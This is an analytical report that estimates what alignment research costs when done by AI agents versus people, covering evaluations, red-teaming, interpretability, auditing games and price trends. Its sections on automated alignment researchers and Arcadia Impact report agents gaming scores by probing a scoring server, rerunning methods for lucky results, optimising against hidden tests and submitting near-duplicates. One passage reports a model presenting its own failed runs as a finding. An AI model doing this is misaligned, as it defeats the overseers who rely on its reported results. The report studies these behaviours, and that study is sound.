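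Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect purposes moved scores in opposite directions. To measure how far off its tests are, a team therefore has to compare them with records of real use, which outside evaluators often don't have.

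Making tests more realistic also takes human time. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the existing seeds by hand and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the median reduction in recognition was 21.7% from the rewriting, 37.2% from the classifier and 47.3% from both together. At an assumed half-hour for each of the 111 seeds, the rewriting cost about $8,300, more than 16 times the estimated fee for a full run. After the rewriting, some models missed the better-hidden bait altogether, so the test no longer measured how they would respond to it.

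Anthropic has since given the auditor a library of real instructions, tools and codebases, which staff assembled by hand. UK AISI improved its own test software until models could not reliably tell real tasks from the same kind of task inside a test, though the models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked.

AI has therefore probably become cheaper than human researchers for exploring a model broadly and for measuring behaviours that a judge can recognise in a transcript. It has not become cheaper for tests that depend on correct answers or real consequences. For tests meant to be valid on the newest models, whether AI is cheaper will depend mainly on how many hours people spend making the tests realistic. Even valid scores have limits. Chen and colleagues used Petri to check their agents' work, but Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world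 misalignment.

### Red-teaming by people and by machines

A human red-teamer tries an attack, studies the response and adjusts the attack. An automated attacker does the same at much greater volume, and a program or a model checks which attempts worked. The accepted result is a distinct flaw that the team can reproduce, so a thousand successful attacks that exploit the same weakness count as one result.

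*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts on Crucible, a platform where people compete to break AI systems. Manual attempts at a challenge succeeded 47.6% of the time, while attempts that used automation succeeded 69.5% of the time. Among the attempts that used automation, the success rate was 76.9% for those with no manual sessions and 63.1% for those that combined manual and automated sessions.

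On these figures, automation costs less per solved challenge as long as an automated attempt costs less than 1.46 times as much as a manual one. Suppose a manual attempt takes two hours and costs $300. Each solved challenge then costs about $630. If an automated attempt takes one hour of human set-up and ten hours of an agent's time at $4 an hour, it costs $190, or about $273 per solved challenge. These estimates use assumed hours, and the comparison depends mostly on set-up time. If set-up takes more than about 2 hours and 40 minutes, automation becomes more expensive.

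The comparison may also overstate the advantage of automation. Only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than the rest, so some of the gap probably comes from their skill rather than the method. A fair trial would randomly assign similar people to each method.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attacks are hard to compare, even in a study designed to include both. Participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average entrant's results understate what a hired expert would achieve. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so their success rate per attempt looks poor even when they are faster or find more flaws. Measuring the cost per distinct flaw would avoid both problems.

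The two methods also tend to miss different flaws. A person making one try a minute would take almost 17 hours to find a failure that appears once in a thousand tries, at an estimated cost of $2,500, so people will usually miss such failures. An automated attacker can make the same thousand tries cheaply, but it will miss any kind of harm that nobody thought to include in its scoring program, which a person reading the response might notice. If a team replaced all its human red-teamers, part of the savings would come from no longer looking for some flaws.

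Sorting the results also takes time. If an automated run returns 50 successful attacks that come from five distinct flaws, and a person spends ten minutes on each attack, the sorting costs an estimated $1,250, or $250 per flaw.

AI is probably already cheaper than human researchers for repeated attacks of a known kind, provided there is a reliable scorer. Success rates on challenges that somebody else designed do not establish whether AI is also cheaper for finding new kinds of flaw.

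### Describing neurons and features

Interpretability researchers often want to know what a single neuron or feature in a model responds to. They extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activity into many simpler components. To describe a feature by hand, a researcher reads passages in which it is strongly active, guesses the pattern and tests the guess on new text. Assuming this takes ten minutes, each description costs $25, and a million would cost $25 million.

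In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons, as *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts. GPT-4 read text that strongly activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activity, so that researchers could compare the simulation with the actual activity.

Later systems kept this division. The pipeline in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) interprets a feature in one step and scores the interpretation in another. The interpreter's input also includes the words that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce next.

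Suppose one description takes 13,000 tokens, 3,000 to write it and 10,000 to score it. It would cost $0.39 at $30 per million tokens, roughly GPT-4's price at launch, and about $0.04 at $3 per million. Both figures are estimates, and only the price per token differs between them.

A different method can reduce the cost further. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which needs no language model to write explanations. It takes a passage that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending of that passage that still activates it. It then describes the feature as a set of short word patterns with wildcards. The paper calls the method much cheaper but substantially less expressive, in that it can't describe patterns that depend on meaning rather than on particular words.

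The weaker point is the quality of the explanations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives an example from Bills and colleagues in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word stop" scored highly under the 2023 method, although it is wrong for most uses of the word. The method mostly rewarded explanations for covering every case in which the feature is active, and penalised them little for also covering cases in which it is not. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become more specific.

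If a researcher checks each description, checking accounts for most of the cost. Each check costs $7.50, assuming it takes three minutes. Under the break-even rule, AI is then worth using at GPT-4's launch price if at least 32% of its descriptions are acceptable, or at the lower price if at least 30% are.

In 2023, AI was already far cheaper than people for rough labels that nobody checks individually, with an estimated AI-to-human cost ratio below 0.02. These labels don't count as accepted results, but they can be useful for searching a large model. A researcher might search a million labels and then check only the 50 features that seem relevant, for about $375. For descriptions that a researcher would rely on, when AI becomes cheaper depends on how many pass a proper check.

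### Finding a planted flaw

Describing features is a step towards finding out what is wrong with a model. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another person, team or agent tries to find it. In December 2025, UK AISI used such a game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Agents do well when they are told what to look for. Gupta and colleagues gave ten models secret instructions to each show a different odd behaviour, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Each comparison took 300 conversations, or an estimated $150 at $0.50 each. But an auditor of a real model would not have the descriptions of the behaviours that Bloom was given in advance.

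For open-ended searches, Anthropic says that its auditing agents can reliably flag concerning behaviour in many settings. Suppose that three people need two days to find a planted flaw, at a cost of $7,200, while an agent's investigation costs $3 and succeeds one time in three, and a person needs an hour to check each report. Including the checking, the agent costs about $459 per flaw found. It would still be cheaper than the team if only one investigation in 40 succeeded. All of these figures are assumptions, but the difference is so large that the agent would still be cheaper even if they were substantially wrong.

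The assumption most likely to fail is that checking takes an hour. In a game, the organisers know the answer and can mark a report right or wrong at once, but nobody has an answer key for a real model. A checker can test a reported flaw, but if the agent reports none, the model may be sound or the agent may have missed the problem.

Repeating an agent's search may not uncover more flaws. If an agent can find a third of flaws easily and the others never, ten investigations will still miss two-thirds of them. A human team that searches differently might find some of those, which would make it worth hiring at many times the agent's price. We can't judge whether agents have become cheaper than human teams for this work until both search the same models under the same conditions, with their hours and fees recorded.

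With people at $150 an hour, the estimates for the three tasks are:

| Task | Human cost | AI cost | Evidence on quality | Largest missing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | $6,000 or more to build one test (est.) | $1,260 for a 170-seed audit with five hours of reading (est.); $1,950 to generate a test of one behaviour and run it on one model (est.) | Judge's scores correlated 0.86 with human labels on 40 transcripts, as Gupta and colleagues found | Human hours needed to make a test valid for the newest models |
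| Red-teaming | $630 per solved challenge, assuming two-hour attempts (est.) | $273 per solved challenge, assuming one hour of set-up (est.) | 47.6% success by hand and 69.5% with automation in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, but with different users | Cost per distinct flaw when both methods attack the same system |
| Interpretability: describing a feature | $25 (est.) | $0.04 unchecked, about $7.50 per attempt with a check (est.) | The 2023 scoring method favoured explanations that were too broad, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Share of descriptions that pass a proper check |
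| Interpretability: finding a planted flaw | $7,200, assuming three people for two days (est.) | $459, assuming one success in three and an hour of checking per report (est.) | Bloom detected nine of ten planted behaviours, with a description of each in advance | Success rates and costs of human teams and agents on the same models |

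## What agents that run alignment experiments cost and deliver

Two 2026 studies by Anthropic's fellows and staff provide the best cost data on a complete research loop, from idea to tested result. Both used automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. In each study, the agents developed training methods, a program scored the results, and human researchers worked on the same problem.

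### The April study of weak-to-strong supervision

Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The models they trained were small, so each training run took less than two hours. The strong model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

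PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If *w* were 60% and *c* were 80%, a method that reached 64.6% would score 0.23, and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97.

Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 by hand in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

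The $22 includes the computing for experiments, whereas the $4 an hour in the August study covers only inference. Much of the apparent drop of about 80% in the price of an agent-hour over four months may come from this difference.

The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human baseline, which puts them below 0.7. Writing a list of directions might take an hour, so it adds very little to the cost of an $18,000 run. However, the agents did worse when the researchers went further and prescribed a fixed workflow.

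### What the $18,000 bought

At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, the two human researchers' time cost an estimated $16,800, plus computing. The agents cost slightly more in total and produced a much better score.

Nobody measured how long people would have taken to reach 0.97, so it is unclear whether the agents were cheaper for the same result. The agents' $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of human research, only eight more than the two researchers had already spent, and those eight hours would hardly have closed the rest of the gap. But the researchers were tuning known methods to set a baseline, not looking for new ones, and the agents started with the researchers' code.

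The $18,000 also excludes human work on the test data, the scoring server and the results. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have. If this work took one person four weeks, the total would rise to $42,000, and the agents would be cheaper only if people needed more than 280 hours to reach 0.97. This comparison is harsh on the agents, because people would need test data and a scorer too.

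Some of the human time goes on stopping the agents from cheating. The agents found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted. In the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could choose that answer and ignore the weak teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and found which groups were usually right. An agent could also train the same model many times and keep the version that happened to score highest.

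In the most elaborate trick, agents used the scoring server to find correct answers. They changed their answer to one test question, resubmitted, and checked whether the score went up. They did this for each of the five questions they were least sure of.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Patches did not end the problem, because the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Unlimited submissions also let the agents tune their methods to the test data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

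The researchers therefore tried the two best methods on new data, adjusting only the settings. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code.

They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they implemented the idea poorly, since they asked the model only for one-letter answers. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the study did not test the 0.97 method in production.

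The cost of an accepted result depends on who is accepting it. For $18,000 plus human time, the agents produced a method that beats the baseline on new data, which is enough for a researcher who wants only that. They produced nothing that a team trying to improve a production model could use, so for that team the cost ratio has no finite value.

A single run is also weak evidence of what a research result costs. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often stall at very different scores, and that much more computing does not close the gap. One remedy is to periodically split the agent into parallel copies that keep its files but start a fresh conversation, then continue from the best copy. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 66% over a single run with the same computing budget. The cost of a research result can therefore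 fall without a better model or lower prices.

### The August study of ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model processes). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent wrote down a proposed method before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model.

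For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results across three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark, and it was disqualified if the model clearly lost general ability.

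Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second.

In the main runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten winning methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

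An AI monitor flagged 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its failure, and none became a reported result.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues trained models using these ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because, unlike the researchers, the agents could see results and revise their work.

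Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because their figure averages the winning methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. For these problems, a team could save the $1,200 it costs to have a person spend eight hours developing an idea. The finding differs from the April result, where vague directions helped, perhaps because the August agents began by surveying the literature.

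### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

Each score depends partly on luck, because training involves randomness and the benchmarks have a limited number of questions. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the highest score probably reflects good luck as well as a good method.

If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points (2.65 standard deviations) above the true value.

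Real methods differ in quality, which reduces the bias. If luck has a standard deviation of σ and true quality has one of τ, the winner's score is too high by about

2.65 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ at 3 points and τ at 10, the bias is 2.3 points. The bias therefore shrinks as the differences between methods grow.

Luck also raises the best human idea's score, but by less. There were about four human ideas per failure, and the top score among four equally good ideas is only about one standard deviation too high. Chen and colleagues also trained each human idea three times, which averages out some of the luck. A fair comparison would require retraining the winners from both sides and scoring them on new questions.

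High scores may also matter less than they seem to. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that a team could stop a search early without losing much.

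### What the $4 an hour leaves out

The table adds other costs to the cost of the agents' inference for one failure. The totals are based on the assumption that all five agents work the full 48 hours, each with a graphics processor that rents for $3 an hour. They also include an assumed eight hours for a person to check the winner's code and logs for cheating, and an assumed 320 hours to build the system that runs the agents, spread over ten failures. The last column converts each total into human research time at $150 an hour.

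| What the total includes | Cost per failure (est.) | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $960 | 6 hours |
| Graphics processors as well | $1,680 | 11 hours |
| Checking for cheating as well | $2,880 | 19 hours |
| A tenth of the cost of building the system as well | $7,680 | 51 hours |

The table leaves out the cost of the benchmarks because human researchers would need them too. Checking 25 examples and 25 responses for each of five benchmarks, at two minutes per item, would add about $1,250 to both the agent and human totals.

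The agents would lose their cost advantage if a researcher who could run experiments and revise the method matched them in less time than the last column shows. Two or three days seems too short to match them, but six might be enough for someone who knows the problem well. Anthropic has since released the system as open source, so later teams can avoid most of the cost of building it.

On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, at a cost of about $420 for inference and graphics processors. Stopping runs early would therefore make them more cost-effective.

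With larger models, graphics processors account for most of the cost. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100 processors. At $3 an hour per processor, each run cost about $48,000 for processor time and $8,000 for inference, or $28 per agent-hour in total. In the 72-billion run, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end, so almost half of the spending produced no further improvement.

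A test on one of Anthropic's own models went better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the 65% was measured on the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for.

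Agents can fail even when their work is scored automatically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match the gains from a recent training technique that they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. The technique was not specifically for alignment, but the task resembles those in the Anthropic studies, where agents also had to find a better training method and measure the improvement. If a result had to match the human one to be accepted, the agents produced no accepted results.

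### Research that no program can score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research depends on what it calls hard-to-supervise tasks, which require judgments that people systematically get wrong. Examples include deciding how much a result in an artificial test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use, and combining many results into an overall estimate of whether a model is safe.

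They expect agents' errors on such tasks to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

This undermines the cost estimate, because even a competent reviewer may accept something false. The agent then looks cheap because the estimate leaves out the cost of the errors that reviewers miss. Paying for more review doesn't help if every reviewer misses the same errors.

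Agents based on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten studies has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be one in five if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. A team that bought ten cheap studies from the same model might have little more evidence than it would get from one.

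Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements. They acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors, and nobody has shown how much worse agents are. They propose testing agents on partly finished research projects whose outcomes are known to people but not to the model. These tests would also provide the missing cost comparison if the researchers recorded hours and fees.

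The alignment team at Arcadia Impact also runs automated research. It gave groups of four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard, and usually let them work for about 16 hours. During each run, the team copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to do.

In one task, the agents taught a model to associate arbitrary concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the transcripts showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly for the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the score.

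Another task was to plant a hidden behaviour that would survive further training of the model. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used those to find a better method. The team considered this its most successful run by far, but the agents' descriptions of their work became so hard to follow that the work was difficult to check.

The most open-ended task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents were resubmitting the same text to try to get a higher score by chance. When the team intervened, the agents kept pursuing a higher score. In a repeat run, the researcher dismissed all the work, although some agents had done useful research part of the time.

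In runs like these, reviewing the agents' submissions would cost far more than running the agents. Five agents working for 16 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $320. Reading 200 submissions at five minutes each costs about $2,500, and five minutes is probably too short, given the researchers' misjudgments.

The research institute Epoch AI has tested agents on work that its staff grade by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round that tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Every piece of work would have needed to be revised or redone. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures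 as a finding about the models.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models all still fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

These results make agents look somewhat less useful than they are. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the test leaves out at least one task that agents can already do. A person can also repair an agent's draft instead of starting again. For an eight-hour task with $32 of inference and two hours of review, the draft saves money if repairs take less than about 5.8 hours. Repair times would therefore be more useful for a cost estimate than the percentage of requirements met.

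### Where agents are already cheaper

The August study comes closest to measuring the point at which AI becomes cheaper than human researchers. The 30 human ideas took up to $36,000 of researchers' time and produced a working method, one that improved every benchmark and kept the model's general abilities, for four of the seven failures. That is at most $9,000 per success. The agents succeeded on all seven at an estimated $2,880 each, including processors and checking, or 0.32 times the $9,000 human figure. Adding a share of the cost of building the system raises the ratio to 0.85. If the researchers spent less than about 2.6 hours per idea on average, instead of the full eight, people would have been cheaper even without counting the cost of building the system.

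AI is probably now cheaper than human researchers for developing training methods for small models, provided that several sound benchmarks measure the problem. Confirming this would require a comparison with human researchers who have the same processors, scoring system and chance to revise their methods as the agents. For weak-to-strong supervision, the agents clearly beat the human baseline, but there is no figure for what it would cost human researchers to get an equally good result. For methods that work on production models, the evidence is too thin to estimate the ratio of AI to human costs.

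No valid cost comparison exists for research that depends on judgments that are hard to supervise. Epoch AI's tasks are not alignment research, and Arcadia Impact's runs had no human group doing the same work. A forecaster can use the August figures to start a cost curve for training methods, but has no figures to start one for deciding what to study or judging whether a model is safe.

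## Choosing the price trend to extrapolate

The August study gives a starting cost for developing a training method with agents. To estimate what the same work will cost later, a forecaster needs a rate of change. People use "the cost of AI" for at least five quantities, which have moved in different directions since 2024:

| Quantity | What it measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | What a developer charges for a million tokens | Almost flat for any one model; lower for new models of equal ability |
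| Fixed-performance price | The lowest price of reaching a set benchmark score | Falling fast |
| Frontier cost | The cost of running the best model of the day on a task | Rising fast |
| Cost ratio at the time horizon | Inference cost divided by human cost, on tasks that a model completes about half the time | Roughly flat |
| AI spending per employee | A company's AI bill divided by its number of staff | Rising at many companies |

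A forecaster who picks the wrong row can get even the direction wrong.

### The price of a token

List prices for tokens are the easiest series to collect because developers publish them. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly fourfold drop each year. But the median can fall because developers release many small, cheap models, even if capable models cost as much as before.

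Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models and found that a given model became only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Buyers gain mainly because developers release better models at about the price of the old ones. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and found that the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

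Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate the fall at about 70% a year in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, again because of new models rather than price cuts. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models.

These rates are sensitive to the data used. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that some models may have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated decline roughly halved under two of the three statistical methods. Two months with major releases accounted for half of the decline, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026. A rate fitted to such a short period depends heavily on which releases it includes.

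Tokens are also a poor unit of work. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen after adjusting for quality. This is only weak evidence that it had not fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months.

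### The price of a fixed level of performance

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with tokens by pricing whole benchmarks. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Its prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems).

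They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. For each benchmark they then fitted

log(price) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logit(score) + *b*₂ × *t*

where *t* is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The logit makes a rise from 98% to 99% count for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The coefficient *b*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price for a given score.

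The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified it fell by a factor of 4.7, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. SWE-bench is the closest of the three to the work of an agent running alignment experiments, so the usual summary of "5 to 10 times a year" is least certain for the tasks that matter most to an alignment forecaster.

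The rate of price decline also depends on the level of performance. Among models in the highest band of GPQA scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. A forecaster therefore needs to know roughly how capable a model must be to do the task.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms. They used open-weight models because any company can download and host them, so competition should keep profit margins small. On GPQA Diamond, these models became 4.6 times cheaper a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Dividing that out leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Without the restriction to the best-value models, the same calculation gives 0.85, or no progress.

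The distinction matters for a long forecast because a developer can give up its profit margin only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same estimate and interval but gives them only half the weight. The other half goes to three studies of the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. The combined figure is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

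Epoch AI's estimates are higher. It earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and warned that the fastest declines might not last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to studying a later period and partly to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI's newer figure of 13-fold a year comes from Emberson and Roodman. According to Zhu, they estimated the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test their result.

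### The cost of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of achieving a given score fell. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The upward trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

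Some of the progress at the frontier therefore comes from spending more to run the models. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

An alignment team may face both trends at once. If it audits the newest model, it has to pay that model's token price, whatever older models cost. But it can use a cheaper model as the judge, provided the judge still agrees with people, and the price of judging should fall.

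### How METR measures time horizons

Neither series includes a human cost, and nobody pays researchers to answer GPQA questions. METR's tasks allow a comparison between AI and human costs because people have been paid to do many of them.

As Tadepalli describes it, METR's updated collection has 228 tasks, from software actions that take less than a minute to research-engineering problems with an eight-hour limit. METR times skilled people on the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded, someone familiar with the task estimates how long it would take. METR then runs each model on the tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against human time, and uses the curve to find the model's 50% horizon.

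On these tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), so it grows about sevenfold a year.

The tasks are tidier than most research because they have a clear scope and a program scores them. Only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more have a measured human time. The other times are guesses, so the human side of any cost ratio for day-long tasks is also uncertain.

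### The dispute over hourly costs

A longer horizon helps a team only if the team can afford to use it. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the best agents were becoming less competitive with people as their horizons grew.

Ord started from a METR chart that plots each model's 50% horizon against the spending allowed per task. The line for people is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curve for an AI model rises at first and then flattens, because beyond some point extra spending barely helps.

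Ord divided the budget for a task by the horizon that budget achieves to get a cost per hour of human-equivalent work, then compared it with about $120 an hour for a software engineer. At the cheapest point on its curve, which Ord calls the sweet spot, a model cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). Costs were far higher near the top of the curve. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

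Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, agents would become able to do a task long before they became affordable, and the delay would grow.

A reply published in 2026 used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. It divided the cost of each run, calculated as tokens used times the model's price, by the cost of a person doing the same task. It then considered only successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. On these tasks, current frontier models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio had not risen from one model to the next as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

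Even if the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays at 3%, a task at the horizon will cost seven times as much each year if the horizon grows sevenfold a year, because a person would also charge seven times as much for it. This doesn't explain the rise in frontier cost that Gundlach and colleagues found, since their benchmark questions stayed the same length and the models used more computing on each.

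The reply also calculated how fast horizons grow on a limited budget. For each task length, it multiplied the chance that a model succeeds by the chance that a success costs less than a chosen fraction of the human price. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 70% of those successes are cheap enough, the product is 56%, so one hour is within the affordable horizon. With limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. At that pace, a limit that halved the horizon would delay each milestone by only about three months.

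### Why the two calculations differ so much

Ord's figure is based on the most a model may spend on any task, while the reply's is based on what it typically spends. Suppose an agent needs $2 for most two-hour tasks but $20 for a few difficult ones. Measuring its full ability requires a $20 limit, or $10 an hour, even though most of its successes cost $1 an hour.

The way METR fits its curve widens the gap. Successes on very long tasks raise the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. The budget must cover these long tasks, but Ord's method divides it by the much shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median for successful runs. Because the error varies this much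 between models, it can also create a false trend.

Ord's evidence has other weaknesses, some of which the essay points out. The rising trend depends mostly on OpenAI's reasoning models, whose prices METR had estimated from those of o1, an expensive earlier model. The chart covers few models, and Ord did not plot cost against release date.

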